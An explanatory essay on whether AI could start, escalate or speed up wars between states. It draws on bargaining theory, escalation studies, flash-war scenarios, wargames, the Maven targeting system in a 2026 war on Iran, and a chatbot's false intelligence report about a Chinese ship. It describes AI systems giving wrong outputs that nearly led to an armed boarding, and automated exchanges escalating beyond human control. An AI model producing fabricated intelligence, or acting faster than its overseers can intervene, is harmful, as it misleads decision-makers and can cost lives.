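# Could AI start or speed up wars between states, and how should governments and companies assess the risk?

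## What does it mean to say that AI could start or speed up a war?

Interstate conflict is the use or open threat of armed force by one state against another. Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that imitates some part of intelligent human behaviour. Armed forces already use it in such conflicts to sort intelligence, suggest targets and steer uncrewed vehicles. Around 2018, security scholars began to ask in earnest whether AI also makes wars between states more likely, faster or wider.

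Much of the early writing dealt with autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a further human decision, and with the pressure to build them because a rival might. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) quotes Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought the United States would turn to such weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an edge by "operating at machine speed".

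The clearest case comes from nuclear strategy, where deterrence rests on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. If AI helped one state track a rival's submarines and missiles, the rival might fear losing its arsenal and feel pressed to act early in a crisis, even if its aims were purely defensive. The fighting that followed need not involve AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this with the railways of 1914. On one reading of the First World War, interlocking timetables forced governments into quick, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, so the railways helped bring on the war even though they worked as designed. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered.

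### Four claims

"AI could cause a war" can mean at least four things, and people often slide from one to another.

- AI causes a war that would not have happened. Two states are rivals but have no crisis between them, and one attacks because of something AI has changed, such as its forecast of who will be stronger in five years.
- AI turns a crisis into a war. The quarrel has an ordinary origin, say a disputed island, and a false alarm or a bad piece of machine advice tips it into fighting.
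- AI makes a war already under way faster. The two sides would be fighting anyway, but they find and strike targets sooner, and their leaders have less time to think between blows.
- AI draws in more states. A war between two countries spreads, for instance because one of them attacks satellites or data centres that belong to a third.

The claim that AI speeds up war is the easiest to check, since anyone with access to the military records can compare the time from detection to strike with and without the software. It is also the least informative, because a faster war is not necessarily larger and may end sooner. To show that AI caused a war, one would have to know what the same governments would have done without it. Historians have studied the role of railways in the outbreak of war in 1914 for a century and still have not settled what governments would have done without them.

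AI can also lead to these outcomes in other ways. In *Computer says, “war”*, Erskine and Miller (2026) describe two ways for AI to enter the decision to go to war, as distinct from its use on the battlefield. The first is automated self-defence, in which a machine itself takes the step that starts the fighting, as when uncrewed vessels from two navies react to each other or a system answers a cyberattack by striking back. The second is decision support, in which a system gathers information, sorts it or makes recommendations, while a person formally decides. Erskine and Miller call more direct use of AI in such decisions "imminent and inevitable", though they concede later in the article that the proposal remains speculative. They describe AI's present role as indirect, helping to collect and analyse the intelligence leaders rely on. The nuclear scenario above requires neither automated self-defence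 nor decision support, because there AI changes what a government fears without taking part in any decision.

### How conflicts escalate

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. It can be vertical, with more destructive weapons or new kinds of target, or horizontal, with fighting over a wider area. Forrest Morgan and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed these ideas for the US Air Force in *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008). They argue that thresholds for escalation are subjective, so two sides can place the same threshold at different points. They distinguish three mechanisms of escalation.

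Deliberate escalation happens when a state knowingly crosses a threshold because it expects to gain. In the First World War, Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare, sinking merchant ships without warning, hoping to strangle the British war economy. All parties had previously considered such tactics unthinkable, and they led the United States into the war (Kilian, 2024, *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*). But Kilian calls direct links between technological progress and conflict tenuous. In this case, submarines widened the war because a government had a strong reason to use them this way.

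Inadvertent escalation happens when one side deliberately does something it did not expect the other to see as escalatory. In late 1950 United Nations forces, having driven the North Korean army out of South Korea, pushed on into the North. American officials had considered the possibility that China would intervene and dismissed it. Chinese leaders had tried to signal that they would, but too subtly, and did not realise that the Americans had missed the message. China entered the war, which went on for two more years. Historians long assumed that the trigger was the advance towards the Yalu River on the Chinese border, but later work in Chinese records suggests it was the crossing of the 38th parallel, much farther south. Military planners, who may have only a week to judge where such a threshold lies, can make the same mistake.

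Accidental escalation results from an act that no responsible leader intended, such as a malfunction or an unauthorised strike. On 24 August 1940 a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The British government chose to respond by sending the Royal Air Force to raid Berlin the following night, and that raid contributed to the German government's decision to bomb British cities through the winter.

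Each kind of escalation needs a different remedy, and the remedies can conflict. Threats may deter a state from escalating deliberately, but they don't prevent it from taking a step it thinks is harmless. The remedy for that is for states to make their thresholds known. Preventing accidents requires training, sound equipment and firm control of one's own forces. RAND warns that measures to deter an enemy may make accidents more likely, while measures to reassure an enemy may suggest a reluctance to fight.

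AI could contribute to all three mechanisms. A government might order an AI-assisted cyberattack knowing its effect, or an autonomous vessel might malfunction and fire. James Johnson has focused most on inadvertent escalation. In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he argues that adversaries have no shared understanding of where AI-enhanced weapons fit among the older steps of escalation. A state could therefore carry out what it considers routine reconnaissance, and its opponent could mistake this for preparation to destroy the opponent's nuclear forces.

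Accidents and misunderstandings can escalate a crisis, but *Wars Are Not Accidents*, from the MIT Center for International Studies, points out that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few conflicts have broken out without policymakers' authorisation. On that record, AI is more likely to lead to war by changing what leaders choose to do than by starting one itself. A flash war, a conflict that escalates through the interaction of automated systems faster than people can intervene, would be an exception. The record is weaker evidence against that possibility than it looks, because in most past crises no machine was in a position to act first.

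### Why states fight although war is costly

If leaders usually choose their wars, the effect of AI depends on why they choose them. The standard starting point is *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995). Because war destroys lives and wealth, both sides would have been better off agreeing to the same result without fighting, and Fearon asks what stops them from doing so.

In the simplest case, two states dispute a prize worth 1. Each has an even chance of winning all of it in a war, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting, so war is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to each. Each state therefore prefers any settlement that gives it more than 0.4. The second state gets more than 0.4 only if the first gets less than 0.6, so any split that gives the first between 0.4 and 0.6 is better than war for both.

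This set of settlements is the bargaining range. It runs from p − c<sub>A</sub> to p + c<sub>B</sub>, where p is the first state's chance of winning and c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub> are the costs of war to each side, as shares of the prize's value. The width of the range is the sum of the two costs, so it does not depend on p. If each side's cost is 0.1 and p rises to 0.8, the range moves to between 0.7 and 0.9, but its width stays the same. In this model, a lead in military AI that both sides recognise therefore gives the weaker side a reason to concede more, but gives neither side a reason to go to war.

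The result assumes that there is some true probability of victory, that leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake, and that the states can divide what they are disputing. Fearon thinks the last assumption is less of a problem than it sounds, because governments can add money or other issues to a deal. That leaves two main ways rational states can fail to reach a bargain that both would prefer.

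One cause of war is private information combined with an incentive to misrepresent it. Each government knows things about its own forces and resolve that the other does not, and each gains from seeming stronger than it is or from hiding its real strength. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how far its army had improved. It could not correct the Russians' estimate by telling them this, because they had no reason to believe it, and explaining its plan of attack would have made the plan easier to defeat.

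The other is a commitment problem, in which a peaceful deal fails because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it later. German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to that promise once it had grown stronger. This kind of fear can lead a state to make a preventive attack, in which it attacks now because it expects to be weaker later. Fearon claims that the problem made German leaders much more willing to risk war, not that it caused the First World War alone.

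### What AI would have to change

AI can make war more likely between states that reason this way only if it shrinks the bargaining range, hides it, or makes the settlements inside it impossible to enforce. The worked example shows how large these changes must be.

AI could make war more likely by making states overconfident. If two states each believe they have a 0.7 chance of winning, and war would cost each of them 0.1 of the value of the prize, each wants at least 0.6 of it and no split satisfies both. At that cost, a deal is possible only while their two estimates add up to no more than 1.2. AI could plausibly push the estimates past that point, because nobody can count it as they count aircraft or missiles. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that secret cyberattacks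 had already compromised its systems. States would also face a sharper form of Japan's difficulty in 1904, since a state that proves its strength by revealing a weakness in its enemy's network gives the enemy a chance to repair it.

Leaders can also be overconfident when neither side has secrets. Analysts with the same facts may judge a complicated technology differently, and Fearon suspected that this ordinary limit on reasoning might explain more disagreements about power than private information does. He knew of no clear case in which leaders in a crisis had lowered their estimate of their chances of victory because the other side stood firm. A decision-support system that overstates those chances would make overconfidence worse, especially if its users have automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

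AI could also give an advantage to whichever state attacks first. If the attacker wins with a probability of 0.65, each state needs more than 0.55 of the prize to refrain from attacking, so again no division satisfies both. If the probability is 0.55, the range of divisions that both would accept narrows to between 0.45 and 0.55. Fearon doubted that such an advantage often causes war by itself, and observed that the powers of 1914 had lived at peace with the same military technology before July. That is less reassuring when the technology changes from one year to the next.

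Lowering the losses from war has a milder effect. If uncrewed weapons cut each side's losses from fighting from 0.1 to 0.02, the range of deals both would accept shrinks to between 0.48 and 0.52. The two sides can still reach a deal, but a small misjudgement is enough to prevent one.

A rapid shift in power can also lead to war, even when both sides agree on their current odds of winning, because they may fight over how those odds will change. *War as a Commitment Problem*, a later development of Fearon's theory, finds that large, rapid shifts in power underlie preventive wars, first-strike attacks and conflicts over the sources of future power. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's two mechanisms to a state on the verge of building AI far more capable than people, and treats the commitment problem as the greater danger. Some current research therefore looks for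 promises that a rival could believe. For example, *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could commit itself not to exploit a decisive lead.

The same model shows how AI could help to keep the peace. Better monitoring of arms agreements would reduce private information, and Rendall and colleagues think very advanced AI might let states make binding commitments. Technology that favours the defender widens the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war. The model doesn't show whether AI makes war more or less likely overall. It also leaves out a good deal because it treats each state as a single rational actor. For example, it covers a drone misfire only from the point when a government decides how to respond.

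### Contributing to a conflict and being harmed by one

People well outside strategic theory have since taken up the question. *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a report from the Washington research institute CNAS, lists accidental exchanges of fire through AI-enabled command systems among the catastrophes that security officials should prepare for. It also judged that, as of 2024, AI had not yet directly changed such risks significantly. The question also matters to intelligence analysts, who must assess rivals' AI and increasingly use AI to do so.

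This question became practical for AI developers when they took on military work. Erskine and Miller report that in November 2024 Anthropic partnered with the data-analysis firm Palantir and Amazon's cloud business to supply its Claude models to US defence and intelligence agencies. That same month, Meta opened its Llama models to US defence and security agencies. In December, OpenAI announced a partnership on air defence with Anduril, a defence technology company. In February 2025, Google dropped its 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons.

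Insurers encounter the subject through the war exclusion, a clause that removes cover for damage caused by war. The clause is hard to apply to an automated cyberattack that no government admits to ordering. Investors read about the subject in securities filings, where companies must describe the main risks to their business.

These groups are asking about two different things, a company's contribution to a conflict and its exposure to one. A company contributes if its products or decisions make war more likely, faster or wider. Its exposure is how, and how much, a war would harm it. The 2024 agreements make it possible for companies to contribute, but they do not show that any model has influenced a decision to fight. A company can also contribute without building AI. Erin Jones and Xiao-Shan Yap, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, describe the satellite service Starlink as critical infrastructure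 for the Ukrainian army and say Elon Musk has shown he can switch it off.

Judging a company's contribution to a war requires asking what governments would have done without the company. Assessing its exposure to the war does not, because its losses are the same whether or not AI played a part. For example, a furniture maker that rents its ordering software from a cloud provider has no part in a war over a distant island, but it stops selling if an attack shuts down the provider's data centre. A developer that supplies an army can face both problems, since the work that makes it useful to one side may make it a target for the other.

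## Can AI make a crisis move faster than people can control it?

Unlike most wars, a flash war would happen without leaders choosing it. Paul Scharre of CNAS, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the American military's first policy on autonomous weapons, has warned of one since at least 2018. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation that runs a podcast, he starts with equipment that navies already have.

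Since at least the 1980s, warships have carried air defences with an automatic mode. When several missiles are coming in at once, the crew may be too slow to respond, so they can let the system detect and shoot down the missiles by itself. Forces have seldom used these modes in combat, and there have been accidents, including in 2003, when American Patriot batteries fired on their own side. For now, machines act alone only in this narrow area.

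Scharre expects competition to widen the gap between how fast machines act and how fast people can respond. Like Robert Work, he thinks that if one force operates at machine speed, its rival will have to automate too, even if the rival's officers distrust the machines. Eventually thousands of drones on each side might react to one another along a whole front. People could still change the overall plan, but they would be too slow to affect the fighting as it happened.

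Neither side can test its software against the enemy's real software, so nobody knows beforehand how the two will interact. If each responds to the other by escalating, the fighting could grow a great deal before a person steps in, and there is no outside authority to halt it. Scharre thinks this world may be several decades away. His guess depends on how quickly armed forces, which he considers conservative, adopt the software as well as on how quickly it improves, so rapid progress in AI does not shorten the wait by the same amount.

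### The crash of 6 May 2010

Scharre models his idea of a flash war on the afternoon of May 6, 2010, when American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about twenty minutes. The staffs of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission give the official account in their joint *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

A large investor used an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold at a rate equal to 9% of the trading volume in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and then quickly resold them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, while their combined holdings rose by only about 200. This trading raised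 the volume, so the investor's program sold faster.

The price of the contract fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. Then an automatic safeguard at the exchange halted trading in it for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise. More than 20,000 trades in individual shares went through at prices over 60% away from those of a few moments earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

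CME Group (2010), which runs the futures exchange, pointed out that the investor's orders were only 1.3% of the contracts traded that day, and less than 9% of trading while the program ran. Perhaps the market was nervous enough to fall anyway. The feedback between the programs is the part that matters for war, whoever was most to blame. As far as anyone has shown, each program did what its owner built it to do.

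The five-second pause was enough because it broke the loop. The exchange could impose it because every order for the contract passed through its computers, and regulators later extended such circuit breakers to individual shares. In CNAS's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), Scharre argues that battlefields have no circuit breakers. Two hostile navies share no authority that could pause them both, and neither would let the other switch off its defences. The sinking of a ship also can't be cancelled afterwards, as a trade can.

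### When speed is dangerous

In a toy model, two automated systems answer each other every 2 seconds, and a person needs 60 seconds to notice the exchange, understand it and stop it. The systems make 30 replies in that time. If each reply is r times as intense as the last, the intensity after n replies is r<sup>n</sup> times what it was at the start.

By the time the person intervenes, the intensity has grown about 237-fold if r = 1.2, or dropped to about 4% of its starting level if r = 0.9. Slower exchanges make both changes smaller.

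| Time between replies | Intensity after 60 seconds if each reply is 1.2 times the last | Intensity after 60 seconds if each reply is 0.9 times the last |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 237 | 0.04 |
| 10 seconds | 3.0 | 0.53 |
| 30 seconds | 1.4 | 0.81 |

So speed is dangerous only when the response rule makes each reply stronger than the last. If the rule makes replies weaker, responding faster ends the trouble sooner. An automatic pause after 10 seconds would limit worst-case growth to about 2.5-fold. The exchange's safeguard worked in roughly the same way in 2010.

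The two sides need not follow the same rule. If one answers with 1.2 times what it received and the other with 0.8 times, each full round multiplies the intensity by 0.96, and after 30 replies it has fallen to a little over half. A cautious side can therefore calm an exchange with an aggressive one, as long as the product of their two multipliers is below 1. Commanders won't like this approach, because the cautious side always takes a heavier blow than it gives back.

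The numbers are invented, and real exchanges run into limits. A side that began with one drone would need 237 for the thirtieth reply. But the model does show that people still have control, most of it before the crisis, when they decide what their systems will respond to and how strongly.

There are reasons to fear they will choose amplifying rules. Burgess Laird gives one in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020). A government may reduce its attacks to signal restraint or make room for diplomacy, but a system programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity could treat the lull as an opening and attack harder. Scharre adds that an officer can work with guidance as vague as "defend yourself, but don't start a war", and doubts that a machine would weigh the consequences the same way.

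### What slows a war down

The most obvious objection is that weapons take time to travel, so a person can intervene between one strike and the next. An anti-ship missile at 850 metres a second takes about a minute to cover 50 kilometres. A cruise missile at the speed of an airliner takes more than an hour to cover 1,000 kilometres.

A missile's travel time protects people from a flash war only if the systems hold their fire until they have suffered damage, or if someone can call the missiles back. Otherwise, a system can fire back as soon as its sensors detect a launch, and the other side can respond in turn, so several salvos could be in the air before the first one hits anything.

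Cyber and electronic attacks reach their targets almost instantly. An analysis published by the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research institute, lists automatic cyber defence among the tasks where people are unavoidably out of the loop, because waiting for a decision would mean losing. An exchange of such attacks might destroy very little by itself, but it could blind a radar or cut a headquarters off from its ships. Officers in charge of much slower weapons would then have to judge, with fewer means of checking, whether an attack was coming. The automated exchange would be over in seconds, but the crisis that followed could last for hours or days with people in command, which would make it closer to inadvertent escalation than to a true flash war.

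Laird describes a slower version, set in the Baltic around 2030. While driving back a Russian invasion, NATO uses swarms of autonomous weapons against air defences and command posts in the Russian territory of Kaliningrad. Russia's nuclear forces rely on some of the same networks, so Moscow could take the attack as the start of an attempt to disarm it. The swarm's targets matter more here than its speed. Speed matters more in another of Laird's worries, that a government will strike first because it expects to lose a war fought at machine speed. That could happen even without machines reacting to each other. In the bargaining model, this fear adds to the advantage of attacking first.

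Jon Lindsay, who studies technology and war at Georgia Tech, doubts that armed forces can automate the decisions that matter in the first place. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), he argues that AI has done well in business because firms have plenty of data, clear aims and stable rules. War offers much less of these because major wars are rare, enemies deceive one another, and governments quarrel over what they are fighting for. Machine learning also works best when its subject changes slowly, so if AI made war faster and more changeable, it would undermine the conditions it needs to work well.

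Lindsay cites David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned in the 1980s from a panel advising on President Reagan's missile defence programme. Parnas thought nobody could make the software trustworthy, because nobody could test it under realistic conditions before it had to work in a war. Military software usually becomes reliable through repairs in the field. During the Vietnam War, debugging notes hung on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

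On this view, AI will spread mainly through well-ordered work such as logistics, administration and intelligence. *Jon Lindsay on NPR's Short Wave Podcast* (Georgia Tech, 2026) quotes Lindsay calling decision-support systems "where the real action is".

Lindsay's argument is partly out of date, because his article treats general-purpose AI as science fiction and the systems of 2026 are far more general than those he considered, though there is still little data about war between major powers. Bad software gives an army a reason not to automate, but doesn't stop it from doing so. Lindsay says that contractors and military services have incentives to oversell AI. An army that believed them would end up fighting an enemy with poorly tested systems that had never been used against it, which is close to what Scharre fears. Lindsay's objection is therefore much less reassuring about hurried armies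 than about careful ones.

### A wargame with thinking machines

No one has observed two major powers fighting with large autonomous forces, so the nearest evidence comes from wargames. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, RAND, 2020) includes one set in a future East Asia. In the game, China, the United States, Japan and South Korea all have many uncrewed and autonomous systems, and players could choose how much autonomy to give them.

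The Sasakawa Peace Foundation analysis describes a wargame in which China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI decision-support system. The attack had little effect because the carrier was not modern enough to depend on that system. Japan and the United States then held exercises around the Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy, and China only watched.

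Next, Chinese AI directed one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American side saw no point in the move, and the blockade failed. China then turned to unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent aircraft and ships to hunt the submarines, China shot down some of the uncrewed aircraft. Japan and the United States then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China fired missiles at their fleets, the fleets withdrew, and China declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking China's carriers if the game had continued.

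RAND concluded from a wargame that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation, but the moves in the game suggest that other causes mattered more. The crisis escalated because one side could not interpret a step that a machine had chosen, and because attacking uncrewed craft seemed to carry little risk. Both would have caused trouble even in a crisis that unfolded over weeks.

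RAND also concluded that escalation was least likely when people made the decisions and machines took the losses, as was mostly the case for Japan and the United States, and most likely when the roles were reversed, as on the Chinese side. But Japan and the United States lost the initiative because of their more cautious arrangement. Their position was much like that of the restrained side in the toy model, which calms the exchange by accepting a worse outcome than its opponent.

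RAND's single game shows that a sequence of events is conceivable, but other players might have stopped at the blockade. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington institute CSIS, reports crisis simulations with a stronger design. CSIS ran them in early 2023 as a randomised trial in which players with at least ten years' experience in national security knew different amounts about how far a rival had adopted AI. Unlike RAND's game, this design can separate the effect of that knowledge from the habits of one group of players.

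### Rules for encounters between machines

If no outside body can halt a crisis between states as an exchange can halt trading, rivals have to agree on rules in advance. The usual precedent is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep their ships at a safe distance from each other, signal their intentions and avoid mock attacks. In a report for CNAS (2021), Michael Horowitz and Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems, an "international autonomous incidents agreement" that would apply especially in the air and at sea. It would aim to prevent accidental escalation and make it clearer how far people had intended a machine's actions.

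*Autonomy and International Stability* (CNAS, 2024), on uncrewed craft in the Indo-Pacific, returns to the idea. According to Breaking Defense (2024), experts in a tabletop game run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt such rules even if China refused them, or accepted them and then cheated. They thought this was the best way to reduce the risk of accidents and unwanted escalation. The toy model partly supports them, because a lower response factor on one side reduces the growth of the whole exchange, whatever the other side does.

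These rules are best suited to peacetime patrols and near misses. An article in War on the Rocks reports that in scenario exercises the rules seemed likely to fail once a full-blown crisis had begun, and that uncrewed systems might then make the crisis more stable. No crew dies when a drone is lost, so there are no deaths to avenge. In RAND's game, though, the lack of a crew also made drones tempting to shoot at.

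Hotlines have a similar limit, because a telephone call cannot interrupt an exchange that lasts 60 seconds. Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, has published a proposal for an American–Chinese "AI hotline" modelled on agreements that Washington and Moscow made in 1963 and 1971. Such a hotline could still stop leaders from escalating further after the exchange, which may matter more if most deaths would come in that slower phase.

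The closest military equivalent to the five-second pause would be a limit built into the weapon, such as a rule that it may respond to attacks three times and must then wait for a person. A state could adopt such a limit on its own, but it would have trouble proving this to a rival that cannot see the code. It would also want to keep the exact limit secret, because an enemy who knew it could attack during the wait.

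### Maven and the first day of the war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. It was the period's first major war in which a large AI decision-support system played a prominent part. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) that Maven, built by Palantir, had helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to use software to pick out objects in drone video. The system now combines satellite images, video and other intelligence, marks possible targets and helps staff match them with weapons. A person formally approves each strike. People argued about the project for years, and an interviewee who investigated it complains in Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that the debate lacked concrete examples of what the AI was delivering.

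The Iran war can help test the claim that AI speeds up the work around a human decision so much that the decision becomes a formality. This is a weaker claim than that AI could cause a flash war, in which machines carry the fighting beyond leaders' control. The Iran war was nowhere near a flash war. Two governments chose to attack, and no published account describes leaders trying to stop the fighting and finding that machines had made that impossible.

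A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but this average is misleading because staff work in parallel. Twenty teams sharing the load would have almost half an hour for each target. Staff can also prepare fixed targets, such as bases and radar stations, months before a war. Judging whether people had time to decide would require knowing how long each of them spent on each target, which the Pentagon has not published.

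### The school in Minab

On the same day, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the American strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). More than 120 of the dead were children. President Trump at first blamed Iran.

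Accounts of what caused the Minab school strike agree that the site had changed but the military had not updated its intelligence record of it (Chennamkulath, 2026, *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*). They disagree about what should have caught the error. Officials involved in an internal Pentagon review described it to Bloomberg, and *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter article hostile to the Trump administration, relays the findings. The findings list flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI as contributing causes, so the article's headline overstates how much the review blamed AI. Newsweek adds that people ignored warnings. The Pentagon had not released the review by late November.

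Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired American general, told a conference in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a human had made the final decision. His account is consistent with Bloomberg's. *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026) reports Palantir's response that there is no evidence its software was at fault. That could be true in a narrow sense if the software correctly processed a record that was wrong. Even then, staff may have trusted the recommendation too much, which would be automation bias, a problem with how people used the system.

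Maven reportedly also ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision in such cases and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

The school could have been hit even without AI, because an outdated record is dangerous in any targeting process. In May 1999, with no AI involved, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists. The strike happened because the CIA had misidentified the building and military databases still showed the embassy at its old address.

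AI may increase how often out-of-date records lead to strikes. If one record in a thousand is fatally out of date, an air force that hits 100 targets a day will make such a mistake about once every ten days, and one that hits 1,000 will make it about once a day, unless checking improves along with the pace. If commanders also decide that AI lets them use fewer analysts, checking gets worse, which is why the reported staff cuts and over-reliance on AI should be considered together. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) quotes a similar view from a Ukrainian drone developer, who saw the strike as an example of a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

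US Central Command, which ran the campaign, drew a different conclusion. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reports that the command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Using AI this way is reasonable if it compares old records with new images and stops a strike when they don't match. It helps much less if the checking system uses the same outdated data, or if officers come to accept its approval as readily as they may have accepted Maven's recommendation.

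### How much of the pace came from AI?

AI probably contributed less to the pace of the opening strikes on Iran than the headline figure implies. On the first full day of the main air campaign against Iraq in March 2003, American-led forces flew about 1,700 sorties, including some 500 cruise missile launches, without anything like today's Maven. The number of targets a force can hit on an opening day depends heavily on how many aircraft and missiles it has ready and how long it has had to prepare its target list. The United States and Israel chose the date of the attack on Iran, so they had time to prepare.

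AI seems to reduce the number of people needed for targeting. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Emelia Probasco, Georgetown University, 2024) found that an American army corps using Maven could match the targeting staff of the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of roughly 2,000. That would let a force keep up its opening pace for longer and find new targets as the old list ran out. The effect should be greatest later in a campaign and against mobile targets, such as missile launchers, where the minutes between detection and strike decide the outcome. But the school was at a fixed address, and the missiles struck it on the first day. Nothing in the public record suggests that anyone had to decide within seconds whether to strike it.

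If the enemy did not force the Americans to hurry, the hurry came from how they had organised the work. The Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy, which Pete Hegseth issued as head of the department in January 2026, treats speed as a goal in itself. Hegseth described military AI as a race that the faster side wins. He wanted the newest commercial models in military use within 30 days of public release, and told the department to accept that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not fully do what its users intend. One of the strategy's seven leading projects is to develop AI agents for managing battles, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes.

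The strategy came out only seven weeks before the war, so it can explain little of what Maven did on the first day. Most of its goals also concern how quickly the forces get new software, not how quickly they fight. The two are connected because faster delivery leaves less time for testing. Thirty days is very little time to find out how a new model behaves when its data are old or when an enemy is trying to fool it, and no amount of testing at home would show how it behaves against another state's machines.

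## Can an error by an AI be mistaken for a hostile act by another state?

An outdated record contributed to a disaster on the first day of the war on Iran, which two governments had already chosen to fight. A similar error could give states that are not fighting a reason to start. A government might act on false intelligence from its own software. An AI system might break into another country's computers and leave the victim to guess who sent it. Someone might also use AI to fake a video or a voice and deceive a leader during a crisis.

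### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report that circulated through the American military falsely claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

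*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest, or cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and got the cargo wrong. The analyst went back to AI to put this answer into the usual format for intelligence reports. The report looked like any other, so its readers had no obvious reason to suspect that the analyst had used AI.

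American forces began preparing to intercept the ship. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo and called the operation off. The ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

This account comes entirely from four unnamed people, according to a long extract from the CNN story in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). All four described the plans to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said military planes were already in the air. Only one source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

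The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not answer CNN's questions. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system (Feng, 2026, *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*). According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), the ship's destination is also unknown.

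None of these accounts explains why officials rechecked the intelligence. If every boarding requires such a review, the safeguard worked, though very late. But the next false report might go undetected if officials rechecked this one only because an officer happened to question it.

### Would boarding the ship have started a war?

If the boarding had gone ahead, China would have been right to see it as a hostile act, because American commanders would have deliberately sent armed people onto a Chinese ship. But China would probably have misjudged the motive. When the search found no nuclear components, Chinese leaders could easily have concluded that the intelligence was a pretext, and an American explanation that a chatbot had made a mistake would have sounded like a poor excuse.

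Something similar happened in 1993, without AI. The United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American warships and aircraft followed it for weeks, until Saudi inspectors with American advisers searched it and found none of the chemicals. The United States refused to apologise, and China was furious but did not use force.

In November 2025, American special forces boarded a ship sailing from China to Iran and destroyed its cargo of military components before letting it go (Ward, *Did US forces raid ship headed to Iran from China*). In April 2026, the US Navy blew a hole in the engine room of an Iranian-flagged cargo ship, the *Touska*, and marines took it over (Fortune, 2026). The *Touska* had recently made several stops in the southern Chinese port of Zhuhai (Fox News). China's foreign ministry expressed concern about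 the "forced interception" and asked all parties to avoid further escalation (Reuters, 2026).

The *Touska* was not a Chinese ship, so its seizure did not directly challenge China's authority over its own vessels. The *Yinhe* was Chinese, but in 1993 China had no navy able to protect it in the Gulf. A boarding in 2026 could have gone worse than either. Troops who believed they were about to find nuclear components might have been quicker to shoot if the crew resisted, and if Chinese sailors had died, Beijing would have found it much harder to settle for a protest.

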